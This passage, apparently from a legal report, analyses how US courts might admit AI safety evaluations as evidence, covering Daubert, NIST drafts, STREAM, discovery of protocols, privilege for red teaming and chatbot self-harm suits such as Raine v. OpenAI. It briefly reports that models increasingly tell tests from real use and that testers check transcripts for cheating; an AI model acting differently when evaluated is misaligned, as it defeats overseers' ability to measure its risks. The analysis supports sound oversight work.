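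The same court later warned judges against giving too much weight to the origin of the research. *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2017) concerned a young man who died of a very rare lymphoma after taking drugs for bowel disease. The trial judge had excluded the family's experts partly because they had formed their opinions for the lawsuit and had not published them. The Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that rare diseases do not attract many published studies. A plaintiff's expert could similarly argue that few studies would be published on a chatbot version that was on the market for four months.

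The National Academies add that the Ninth Circuit's suspicion in *Daubert* concerned research on general causation, meaning whether a substance can cause a given type of harm. Nobody can study what made a particular person ill until that person is ill, and by then a lawsuit may already be likely. By analogy, a judge should be wary if an expert invents a test for trial to show that chatbots encourage self-harm. The same objection would be unfair to an expert who sends the plaintiff's own messages to the same version of the model, because nobody had reason to do that before the injury.

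### The American standards

A method does better under *Daubert* if standards control how people use it and the expert followed them. In late 2026 most of the American documents on AI evaluation are voluntary, and many are drafts. They come mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses CAISI. (NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls NIST's center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, which is apparently CAISI's new name.)

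- **Misuse (NIST AI 800-1).** This advises developers on managing the risk that people will deliberately misuse their models. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Guidelines* (2024), a web page from CAISI's predecessor, listed it in January 2025 as a second public draft.
- **Benchmarks (NIST AI 800-2).** This covers how to choose, run and report automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the first draft until March 31, 2026.
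- **Statistics (NIST AI 800-3).** NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* announced this as a completed report. Using 22 models and three benchmarks, it demonstrates a way to estimate a model's accuracy beyond the particular questions in a test, along with the uncertainty and the difficulty of each question.
- **Custom tests (NIST AI 200-2).** This sets out a four-stage method for organizations that want to build their own evaluations. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), comments on the first draft were due by October 6.
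- **Uplift studies (NIST SP 2400-801).** NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened the first draft for comment on November 24, with a deadline of February 22, 2027. "SI" stands for super intelligence.

An expert can cite a draft to show what specialists recommend, but can hardly claim that it controls the method. A lawyer trying to exclude an evaluation will want to quote NIST's statement, made when it published the benchmark draft, that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge."

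The government has also started a voluntary testing program that could become more useful in court than written advice. Defense One (2026) reported in July that NIST would give developers "blind" data, which their models have not seen, and score the results with common measures. The program begins with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. If NIST extended it to dangerous capabilities, an expert could cite a score from a test that the developer did not write or grade.

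A standard is of little use at a Rule 702 hearing if outsiders cannot read it. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had finished a framework for testing advanced models by August 3 without disclosing the document or its measures. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) later found that it was still unpublished. If a developer testified that it had complied, neither the plaintiff nor the judge could check that claim without seeing the framework.

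### International guidance and its limits

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, provides more detailed government guidance. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom. They completed the document in July as their first statement of best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

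The network asks testers to define the ability they want to measure before they start, and to explain why the chosen questions measure it. It also asks them to record the model version, the settings and whether safeguards were on, and to keep complete logs of the model's answers and the grader's decisions. Testers should compare an LLM grader's decisions with those of human graders and report the uncertainty of the results. They should also read transcripts for signs of cheating and report any model output that mentions being tested. A lawyer could ask about each of these practices in a deposition.

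One of the network's rules is that testers who adjust their prompts to improve a score should do so on one set of questions and report results from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70% to 80% of the questions for adjustment and the rest for the final result. It describes ignoring this rule as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. The mistake usually inflates the score, so it would damage a plaintiff's claim that a model had a dangerous ability. It would do less damage to a developer's claim that its model lacked the ability, because the developer could reply that the model had done badly even with an unfair advantage.

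The guidance leaves out much of what a safety lawsuit would involve, including red teaming, uplift studies, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. It refers readers elsewhere for most of the problems specific to AI agents. It also assumes that an outside tester is using an existing evaluation, whereas developers often write their own. An expert could therefore follow every recommendation and still have no official support for a conclusion about safety.

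The European Union is more demanding. The network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result comes from what the testers think they measured, and external validity means it holds outside the test. Companies sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code does not bind an American judge, but a plaintiff's expert could ask why a developer that had signed it offered weaker evidence in a US court.

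### STREAM, industry guidance and auditing

McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM is a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests in system cards. Its first version, from August 2025, has 28 criteria, and 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society advised on it. Under these criteria, developers should describe the threat the test relates to, give a sample question and answer, and state the number of questions, the exact model version, the elicitation methods and any comparison with human performance. They should also disclose notable disagreements about what the results mean, and how much time staff had to interpret them before release.

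The criteria most useful to a judge concern the developer's conclusions. A developer should state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability, what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, and whether it wrote these down before testing. A card that met these criteria would answer much of the objection about testability, because nobody could suspect the developer of choosing the threshold after seeing the score.

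When details could help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers give them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and print that body's statement in the card. The statement would reassure readers, but as evidence it would raise the same hearsay problem as other outside reports, and the other side would want to question its author.

STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a developer could meet nearly all of its criteria by describing a bad evaluation perfectly. Outsiders can at least apply it without the developer's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* compared three model cards from spring 2025 against STREAM.

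*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) also points out that several developers already give national institutes many details that they do not publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, has published a classification of biological evaluations. This helps experts use the same names for the same tests, but it does not tell anyone what score is safe enough. (Whether following industry practice amounts to reasonable care is a separate question, which belongs to the law of negligence.)

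McCaslin and colleagues cite "Audit Cards", a 2025 proposal that evaluators report what resources and access they had and who independently reviewed their work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes auditing developers at four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit to continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If courts saw such audits regularly, a judge could ask which level an evaluation had reached. AI auditing is not yet an established profession with rules that a court could hold an expert to.

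### Which experts have to accept the method

General acceptance is one factor among several in federal court, but it can decide admissibility in New York, or in California if a judge applies *Kelly*. Whether a method is generally accepted may depend on whose acceptance counts. Firearms examiners accepted their own method for decades while scientists outside the profession doubted it. In *Kelly*, the prosecution relied on a police officer who ran a voice identification unit to testify that voiceprints were accepted. California's supreme court questioned whether one witness could speak for a scientific community, and whether a man who had built his career on the technique could judge it fairly. A developer that called its own head of evaluations to testify about acceptance would face the same two objections.

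Developers, government institutes and academic researchers all use evaluations, and they broadly agree that testers can learn something about what a model can do by giving it well-designed tasks and scoring the answers properly. The international guidance and STREAM both depend on this assumption.

They disagree much more about what particular tests measure. This is a question of construct validity, which the international network defines as whether an evaluation measures the concept it is supposed to measure. A test meant to measure reasoning, for example, might reward a good memory instead. In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. The review found widespread weaknesses in how the benchmarks defined, sampled and scored the abilities they were meant to measure. Only 16% of the benchmarks used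 statistical tests to compare models.

Those benchmarks came from peer-reviewed venues, so publication is weaker evidence of reliability here than in an older science. Developers can reply that the benchmark review covered tests of all kinds and that dangerous capability tests may be better. Some may be, but a developer would have to show this for the test it wants to use.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 is the closest thing to a statement from the whole field. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts helped to write it. The report concluded that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in practice. It also warned that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. A plaintiff could offer the report to show that the scientific community has serious doubts about safety conclusions based on such tests.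 However, the report relies on evaluations for its own account of what models can do, so it does not reject them altogether.

A judge should therefore ask separately whether specialists accept the technique and whether they accept the conclusion drawn from it. Doctors accept that a cuff measures blood pressure, but they would not declare a patient healthy from a normal reading alone. Specialists may agree that a model scored 30% on a set of virology questions and still disagree about whether it could help someone start an epidemic. Inferring that a model is safe because it passed a test requires further assumptions about how well the test drew out the model's abilities, who might misuse the model, and how well its safeguards will hold. Neither the international guidance nor STREAM endorses that inference. The network put interpretation outside its scope, and McCaslin and colleagues say STREAM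 does not assess developers' conclusions about risk.

The same applies to a plaintiff who argues that a model is dangerous because it failed an evaluation. A high score on biology questions shows knowledge, but a person with that knowledge might still be unable to do the laboratory work.

Courts can already draw this distinction. In *In re Marriott International* (2022), a data-breach case that the National Academies cite for its summary of the law, one factor listed by a federal court in Maryland was whether the expert's field has a record of getting "the type of opinion" in question right. Evaluators can probably meet that standard for opinions about scores under stated conditions, but they would have trouble finding a community that generally accepts their method for concluding that a model is safe.

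### The questions judges are told to ask

The Federal Judicial Center distributes the Reference Manual to federal judges. Baker and Hobart's chapter mainly concerns the output of AI systems, such as a facial recognition match that a prosecutor offers as evidence. Evaluations are evidence about an AI system, so the chapter applies to them mostly by analogy. It applies more directly when an LLM grader produced the scores, because those scores are themselves AI output. When they wrote the chapter, Baker and Hobart knew of no court that had applied the Daubert factors to AI.

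Baker and Hobart advise judges to examine each application separately, because accepting a field does not mean accepting everything in it. People may accept the idea of driverless cars and still doubt that a given model is ready for the road. Baker and Hobart therefore do not expect one leading case to settle the admissibility of AI evidence, as one did for DNA. They also find it hard to imagine credible peer review without access to the algorithm and data. In a February 2026 blog post, the litigator Nick Dellefave tells lawyers to exploit any review that lacked such access.

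OpenAI's ProtocolQA test of o3, reported in the model's April 2025 system card, shows how their questions would apply to an evaluation. OpenAI gave the model 108 questions. Each described a laboratory procedure containing a serious error and the disappointing result, and the model had to say how to fix the procedure.

| Question for the judge | Answer for ProtocolQA |
|---|---|
| Did the designers intend this use? | Only in part. FutureHouse wrote the questions to measure help with ordinary biology research, and OpenAI used them to help assess weapons risk. |
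| What is the baseline? | Nineteen scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience took the test. |
| What are the false positive and false negative rates? | The score does not provide them. They would require models already known to be dangerous or safe. |
| Could other experts review it? | They could examine FutureHouse's published questions, but would also need OpenAI's open-ended version, its grading and the model's answers. |
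| Is it as accurate in real conditions as in testing? | The test cannot show this, because the model proposed fixes in writing and nobody had to carry them out. |
| Do specialists accept this application? | They would probably accept it as a test of troubleshooting knowledge. They have much less reason to accept it as a measure of weapons risk. |

If the missing records were supplied, an expert could probably testify about how well o3 found errors in written procedures compared with trained scientists. OpenAI's broader conclusion, that o3 had not reached the company's "High" threshold for biological risk, relied on several tests and on OpenAI's judgment about how to combine them. An expert defending that conclusion would need to explain the judgment as well as the scores, and the questions in the table would apply to each test.

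## Unpublished protocols and access to the model

OpenAI holds the records missing from the ProtocolQA example (the open-ended questions, the grading and the model's answers) and has understandable reasons not to publish them. A competitor could copy the prompts and scaffolds that bring out a model's full ability. Publishing a good test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus would also publish correct answers about growing one. If the questions become public, later models may be trained on them and score well from memory.

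A judge can address commercial concerns by keeping the documents from competitors' staff, as judges routinely do in patent cases. Everyone who receives the test questions must also keep them out of any chatbot that trains on user input, so that the test stays uncontaminated. Hazardous answers need the tightest control, because a leak could hurt people outside the lawsuit. A developer that objects to disclosure should have to identify which of these problems each document raises. Much of a protocol, such as the model version, the number of attempts and the stopping rules, is neither dangerous nor very useful to a competitor.

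Some nuclear-related evaluations may be unavailable to litigants. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Energy Department, has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting. If the government successfully claimed the state secrets privilege, which the Supreme Court recognized in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), neither side could use the results, even under a protective order.

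### What the other side can demand

Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a retained expert's report to include the "facts or data considered by the witness". This covers what the expert read and rejected as well as what the expert used. If a developer's expert studies the full protocol, the plaintiff is entitled to see it too. Rule 37(c) normally bars a party from using anything it should have disclosed but did not. An expert who reads only the system card avoids having to disclose the protocol but has much less to base an opinion on.

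A developer can disclose less at first by calling its own head of evaluations as an expert witness. Employees who do not regularly testify don't have to write a full report, and the lawyers only have to provide a summary of the facts and opinions the employee will testify to. The plaintiff must then request the protocol as an ordinary document.

Rule 26 gives much stronger protection to experts whom a party consults but does not call. A plaintiff's lawyer could pay three consultants to attack the same model and call only the one who got a harmful answer. The developer would normally not see the other two results unless the testifying expert had considered them. This makes the problem of unreported tests worse, and the developer's lawyer should ask about such tests in the deposition.

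Each side can also request relevant, unprivileged material if the request is proportional to the needs of the case. When judging proportionality, judges consider each side's access to the information, which helps plaintiffs because the developer has nearly all of it. Rule 34 lets parties test or sample electronic data as well as read it, so a plaintiff can ask to run the model.

The wording of a discovery request can determine which evidence a party receives. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes how the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant's suit over automated screening, asked for the data Workday had used to check its tool for bias. Workday answered that the tool was "an algorithm, not a model", so no evaluation data existed, although its fact sheet mentioned statistical testing for bias. The court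 accepted the answer. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors suing Meta learned of an internal database and a set of dashboards only because one document linked to them. Meta had never searched either source. A plaintiff looking for evaluation results should ask for dashboards and test logs by name, and for "assessments" and "red teaming" as well as "evaluations".

### Sharing a protocol without publishing it

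Courts usually protect confidential documents with a protective order under Rule 26(c), which limits who may read them and what readers may do with them. These orders often exclude anyone with ties to a competitor. In AI, a strict order could disqualify many of the people who understand the tests, because they have worked for one developer or take research money from another. Barring only competitors' current employees and active consultants would leave plaintiffs more experts to choose from.

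If the developer will not release copies, the expert can inspect the material on the developer's premises or servers. The inspecting side then depends on its opponent's equipment. In copyright litigation, OpenAI let the newspapers suing it search its training data on two virtual machines. The newspapers said they had spent more than 150 hours on this work when OpenAI engineers erased their programs and search results from one of the machines in November 2024. OpenAI blamed improper handling of the machine. It recovered much of the data but not the folder structure or file names, and the newspapers said they could no longer use it to trace their articles. An order for such an inspection should let the visiting expert take away a copy of the results.

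A judge can also read sensitive material privately. This works well for deciding whether a document is privileged but poorly for deciding whether a grader is accurate, because nobody who understands the subject is there to object. Confidentiality during discovery may not last until the hearing. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler Group* (2016), the Ninth Circuit required "compelling reasons" to seal papers filed with a motion that is more than tangentially related to the merits. A recipe for a toxin would easily meet that test, but an embarrassing score would not.

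Federal Rule of Evidence 706 lets a judge appoint a neutral expert. In a civil case, the parties usually pay the expert in shares the judge sets. The expert must tell both sides what they found, and either side may question them under oath. A neutral expert could rerun an evaluation without giving the plaintiff the hazardous questions. But the plaintiff's lawyer would have trouble cross-examining a witness about questions the lawyer had never seen, so at least one expert on each side should also have access to them.

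### Lessons from DNA-mixture software

Courts have heard disputes about secret methods for years in cases involving software that interprets DNA mixtures. When a sample contains DNA from several people, the software calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed mixture if the suspect contributed to it, divided by the probability if an unrelated person did instead. TrueAllele, a widely used program, is made by the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, which treats the source code as a trade secret. Cybergenetics co-founder Mark Perlin testifies about the results for prosecutors.

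In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), California prosecutors used TrueAllele to link Martell Chubbs to a 1977 murder. Tashea recounts in *Trade secret privilege is bad for criminal justice* that the trial judge allowed the defense to examine the code under a protective order. The appeals court reversed because patents and published articles already described the method and Chubbs had not shown a particular need for the code. The opinion is unpublished, so California lawyers generally cannot cite it as precedent.

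Its reasoning is also weak, because a published method leaves many choices open. Cybergenetics (2022) compared nine programs and formulas on the Chubbs data and found likelihood ratios from about ten thousand to more than a quintillion. All of them implicated Chubbs, but no one could have known from the general approach alone how strong the evidence was.

The New Jersey Appellate Division reached the opposite result in another murder case, *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Perlin had estimated that reading TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code would take eight and a half years. Cybergenetics first offered to let a defense expert read the code under video surveillance, with only handwritten notes allowed and an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The expert objected that he could not run the code under these terms. The court ordered access under a protective order, reasoning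 that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information and gives no reason to hide it from a defendant.

Under *Pickett*, a defendant must show a particular need. The judge considers whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support, how specific it is, how the court can protect the company's property, and any other relevant factors. The court relied partly on earlier reviews of other programs. An audit of New York City's program, FST, found that the code left out some DNA data, an omission nobody could have discovered from the documentation. The court also described coding errors in STRmix, a competing program. STRmix (2021) replied that some statements about it in the briefs were incorrect.

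In *United States v. Gissantaner* (Sutton, 2021), the Sixth Circuit considered whether STRmix results were admissible at all. Police had found a gun carrying DNA from three people, and STRmix calculated that the mixture was 49 million times more likely if Daniel Gissantaner was one of them. The trial judge appointed two neutral experts. Both considered STRmix reliable in general, but they disagreed about this sample, in which the relevant contributor had left only eight or nine cells. The judge excluded the result. According to Duke Law's *Amicus Brief in Gissander* (2020), she focused on the Michigan police laboratory's failure to validate the software properly for samples this complex. The Sixth Circuit reversed her decision.

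These courts disagreed about how far to trust a developer's validation of its own product. In *Chubbs*, the judges accepted studies written largely by Perlin as a reason to deny access. In *Pickett*, the judges objected that he had written six of the seven peer-reviewed studies and that nobody independent had checked whether the code implemented the method correctly. Sutton held that peer review does not require independent authors, because the anonymous reviewers are independent. His argument is sound for the design of a method but much less convincing for the code, since journal reviewers read the paper and rarely run the program.

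In March, the Third Circuit refused the defense in a federal gun case access to the code of TrueAllele, a DNA analysis program. Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, wrote that "Daubert is not a criminal discovery device" and that the defense could test the program without the code. The defense had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 other DNA profiles to try on it. Five other programs had given similar likelihood ratios. One defense expert had examined TrueAllele's code in an earlier case but identified no specific fault from that review.

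Cen and colleagues found 24 TrueAllele proceedings in which the parties fought over the source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. Of the three exceptions, one court applied *Frye*, one applied *Daubert* and one used Virginia's mixed test, so the choice of standard seems to have made little difference. Their count lists no federal refusals, so it appears to omit *Anderson*, in which the trial court also refused to order disclosure. Because judges in these cases often cite one another, the 21 refusals are weaker evidence than 21 independent decisions would be.

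An AI developer should not expect the same success in a civil suit, because it would be the defendant and subject to full civil discovery, whereas Cybergenetics was not a party to these prosecutions. If the developer offers its own evaluation, it must also prove that the evaluation was reliable, which a secret protocol makes harder. *Anderson* suggests a reasonable compromise. A plaintiff who can run the same model version, send labeled answers through the LLM grader and read the prompts may not need the weights or the training code. If the plaintiff has only the system card, they are in the position of the defendant in *Chubbs*, with a description of the method but no way to check how the testers carried it out.

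### A proposed test for access

Cen and colleagues argue that plaintiffs in AI cases often can't get the evidence they need to justify access without already having access. As a remedy, they propose a three-part test for judges, based on existing discovery law.

1. The judge compares what each side has: models, data, documentation, logs, expertise, computing power and infrastructure. The request fails if the plaintiff could already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the developer has.
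2. The judge divides the benefit of the requested access to the plaintiff by its risk to the developer. That ratio must be at least as high as the ratio for a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim.
3. The developer may offer a substitute, such as supervised testing or a neutral expert, if it is just as useful for proving the point and its ratio of benefit to risk is no worse. It may even let the jury assume the worst instead of granting access.

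The third step is the most useful because it shifts the dispute from whether to hand over the model to which experiment the plaintiff needs to run. The procedure is designed so that a developer can cite the risk of a leak but cannot end the discussion by calling something a trade secret.

The second step is harder to apply. Suppose running the model is worth 10 units to the plaintiff and carries 1 unit of risk, a benefit-to-risk ratio of 10. Adding the developer's internal test records raises the benefit to 40 and the risk to 8, which lowers the ratio to 5. If the baseline is running the model, the request for the records fails, even though they may be the only proof of what the developer knew. If the judge decides that proving negligence requires the records, they become part of the baseline and the request passes. The judge therefore has to make that legal judgment before doing the arithmetic.

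The test also measures benefit by what the plaintiff would have to spend to obtain equivalent access. This makes sense for computing power, but money can't recreate an internal email. The test also counts only the risk to the party producing the evidence. A leaked set of virology answers would mostly endanger other people, and leaked chats would mostly harm the users who wrote them. Judges who use the test should count those risks too.

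### Twenty million conversations

The largest dispute over access to AI records so far concerns users' conversations with ChatGPT. The New York Times and other newspapers, which accuse OpenAI of copyright infringement, sought the conversations to learn how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations and eventually accepted 20 million. The parties then disagreed about whether OpenAI had to hand over the whole sample or only the relevant part.

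OpenAI (2025) argued that removing names and contact details does not make a conversation about someone's finances or immigration status any less private. It proposed searching the sample of 20 million conversations for those connected to the newspapers' work. According to OpenAI, the newspapers themselves estimated that these make up 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations, or 200 to 1,200 of the sample.

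Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. She reasoned that even those with no copied text were relevant to OpenAI's defense that it made fair use of the articles. According to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), the safeguards she relied on were the reduction from tens of billions of logs, the removal of identifying details, and a protective order. Judge Sidney Stein affirmed her rulings on January 5 and did not require her to choose the least burdensome option, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected text.

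Plaintiffs in an injury suit could use the same reasoning. If a developer defends itself by citing a low rate of harmful answers in testing, conversations in which nothing went wrong become relevant, because they help show whether the rate was also low in real use. Measuring the rate of a rare harm requires a large sample. If one conversation in 100,000 went badly wrong, a random sample of 20 million would contain about 200 of them, while a sample of 10,000 would probably contain none. But conversations about suicide or illness are far more sensitive than most of what the newspapers were looking for. A judge might reasonably have a neutral expert search the logs first and give the parties only the matching conversations.

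### When the model is gone

A plaintiff may win access to a model that the developer has already retired from public use. Retirement does not necessarily destroy a model, and Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. To recreate what the user saw, the expert needs the weights as well as the developer's standing instructions to the model, the filters, any stored memories of the user and the rules that sent some requests to a different model.

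Rule 37(e) governs lost electronic information in federal court. It applies if a party should have kept the information for a current or expected lawsuit, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss hurts the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm. For a lost model, the judge could bar the developer from using its own favorable tests of that version. The judge may tell jurors to presume that the lost information was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or decide the whole case against that party, only after finding that it intended to deprive the other side of the evidence.

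The duty to preserve begins when a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable. A developer that deletes an old version on a fixed schedule, before any complaint about it, has probably done nothing wrong under the rule. A developer that deletes it after receiving a letter from a dead user's family is exposed to serious sanctions. The parties may also dispute whether other evidence can replace the deleted version. A copy of the same weights without the original filters would be a good substitute for showing what information the model contained, but a bad one for showing what the user would have received.

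A plaintiff's lawyer should therefore write to the developer early and list every component it should preserve, including the LLM grader. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, the newspapers said they learned only in November 2024, almost a year after suing, that the company was not preserving its output logs. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. That general obligation ended by agreement in September 2025.

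### Red teaming directed by lawyers

A developer may argue that its red-teaming results are privileged because its lawyers ordered the work. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. The work-product rule protects material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. Neither protects the underlying facts. An engineer who saw the model give instructions for a bomb must answer questions about it, even if the engineer also told a lawyer.

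No court appears to have decided how these rules apply to red teaming of a language model. The closest cases concern investigations after data breaches. Before a hacker stole Capital One's customer data in 2019, the bank had already arranged for the security firm Mandiant to respond to such incidents. After the breach, the bank's law firm signed a new agreement with Mandiant for essentially the same work. In *In re Capital One* (2020), a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to produce Mandiant's report on the breach, because Mandiant would have written a very similar report even without a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about fifty employees, four regulators and an accounting firm.

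In *Wengui v. Clark Hill* (2021), a hacked law firm claimed it had run one investigation for business purposes and another for its lawyers. The court found little evidence that the first had produced separate findings, and ordered disclosure. After Target's data breach, one team from Verizon investigated for the payment card companies while another worked for Target's lawyers. By contrast with *Clark Hill*, the court in that case protected most of the second team's work from disclosure in 2015.

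By analogy, a developer that red-teams every model before release would struggle to argue that the tests were legal preparation, since its own safety policy requires them anyway. Tests that lawyers order after a complaint, through a separate team that reports only to them, have a much stronger claim to work-product protection. Even then, the plaintiff can obtain factual work product by showing that it substantially needs the material and has no practical way to get the equivalent. The plaintiff could easily show this if the developer had deleted the model version it tested.

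Developers can fairly reply that their staff will write less candidly if every failed test may become a trial exhibit. The Ninth Circuit considered this argument in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), in which an injured sailor sought the minutes of a ship's safety committee. The court refused to recognize a privilege for routine safety reviews conducted before an accident, on the ground that companies have good reason to run them anyway. The decision makes the argument harder for an AI company to win in California federal court.

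The privilege is stronger for the lawyers' own messages. Konnath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says* that Stein had set aside an order to disclose OpenAI lawyers' communications about deleted training datasets. In *Mobley*, Workday argued that even the data behind its bias audits was protected, because a lawyer had chosen which fields to include. According to Cen and colleagues, the court asked for further briefs and left the question undecided. If Workday's argument succeeded, a company could hide almost any test by having a lawyer choose the questions.

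### Relying on a review that stays secret

A developer that keeps a review secret cannot then use it at trial to show that it was careful. The Ninth Circuit held in *Chevron v. Pennzoil* (1992) that a party may not use privilege "both as a sword and a shield". Pennzoil had argued that its tax position was reasonable because lawyers had approved it, which put their advice in dispute. A developer that testified it had released a model because a privileged red-team report was reassuring would likewise have to produce the report or drop the claim.

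If a developer deliberately gives part of a privileged report to the court or to a federal agency such as CAISI, Federal Rule of Evidence 502(a) can require it to disclose other parts on the same subject that should in fairness be considered together with the first.

In *Musk v. Altman*, the Northern District of California reached a similar result without deciding whether OpenAI had waived privilege. Musk had complained that OpenAI was disclosing privileged material selectively. The court excluded most of the evidence about the law firm WilmerHale's investigation to avoid a mini-trial on it. OpenAI could not "bolster its position" by describing the scope or nature of the firm's work, and the judge saw no basis for admitting the board's draft resolutions or the press release announcing the results.

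In a suit over careless testing, where the quality of the review is a central issue, the judge would have more reason to insist on disclosure of the protocol. The developer's contract with the outside laboratory may then cause difficulty. If it forbids the laboratory to discuss its methods, or lets the developer remove findings before publication, the plaintiff can ask jurors to consider what is missing. A developer that expects to cite an outside review should agree with the laboratory in advance that it will keep its full logs, produce them under a protective order and send someone to testify.

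## Whether a test result bears on the harm in the case

A court could exclude a plaintiff's expert's test result because it did not bear on anything the jury had to decide, even if the expert had the full protocol and a working copy of the model and ran a sound test. The Supreme Court illustrated this requirement, called fit, in *Daubert*. Knowledge of the moon's phases can help jurors decide whether a certain night was dark, but it cannot help them decide whether someone acted irrationally because the moon was full unless there is good evidence that full moons have that effect.

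In *Joiner*, the Court found "too great an analytical gap" between the experts' data and their opinion. The data came from infant mice injected with massive doses of PCBs, while Joiner was an adult whose alleged exposure was far smaller. The Court did not reject animal studies in general, but it faulted these experts for not explaining why the mouse results applied to Joiner. An expert can close such a gap with evidence, for instance by showing that small doses have the same effect as large ones.

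Judges also require an experiment that re-creates an accident to be run under substantially similar conditions. In *Fusco v. General Motors* (1993), the company wanted to show film of a car staying under control on a test track after a steering part came loose. The First Circuit upheld the film's exclusion because the conditions were not close enough to those of the crash. Courts are less strict about an experiment that only illustrates a general principle. By analogy, an expert who presents an AI test as a re-creation of what happened to a user will have to match the conditions closely, but will have more freedom if the test is used only to show what a model can do.

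### Hard cases and ordinary conversations

Developers often choose test conversations because earlier models handled them badly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an updated GPT-5 model complied with the company's policy in 91% of more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI had selected these conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and it warned that the error rates did not represent average use. An expert therefore could not tell jurors that the model mishandles 9% of ordinary conversations about suicide.

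A plaintiff can reply that the case is about the user who was hurt, not the average user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the company's tests of sensitive situations as close to a "worst case", typically using very long conversations that already contain bad replies from older models. Some plaintiffs' conversations match that description well. Whether the test fits the case depends on how closely the plaintiff's transcript resembles the test conversations, which an expert can check.

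*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared published tests with 20,000 real conversations on Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. In the tests, Ash gave enabling or harmful answers to between 0.4% and 11.27% of prompts about suicide and self-harm. Among the real conversations, clinicians found three (0.015%) in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources.

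The tests differed from the review of real conversations in two ways besides their artificial difficulty, to which a developer might attribute the whole difference in results. The tests covered only Ash's conversational model, while real users also had a separate system that looks for signs of risk and displays crisis resources. The review of real conversations also counted missing crisis resources, not harmful answers, so a conversation in which a chatbot gave a hotline number and then encouraged the user to die would have passed. The distinction between missing resources and harmful answers would matter in *Raine v. OpenAI*, the suit over the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's defense that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

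The Ash study also has weaknesses. Four of its six authors work for Ash's maker, and the clinicians read only conversations that an LLM grader had flagged and the safety system had missed. The abstract gives general-purpose models a harmful-answer rate of 29.0% to 54.4%. But the upper figure is how often GPT-5 directly answered a set of 30 questions, some of them harmless, such as a request for advice from someone having suicidal thoughts. GPT-5 never directly answered any of the six questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous.

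The people in a test may also differ from the person who was hurt. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* included the company's first dedicated evaluations for users under 18, more than a year after Adam's death.

### The two GPT-4o scores in Raine

Adam's parents allege in their *First Amended Complaint* (2025) that he and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages a day. They argue that OpenAI had tested the wrong thing, citing two scores from the GPT-5 system card of August 7, 2025. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, scored 100% for "self-harm/instructions" on single prompts but 73.5% on multi-turn dialogues.

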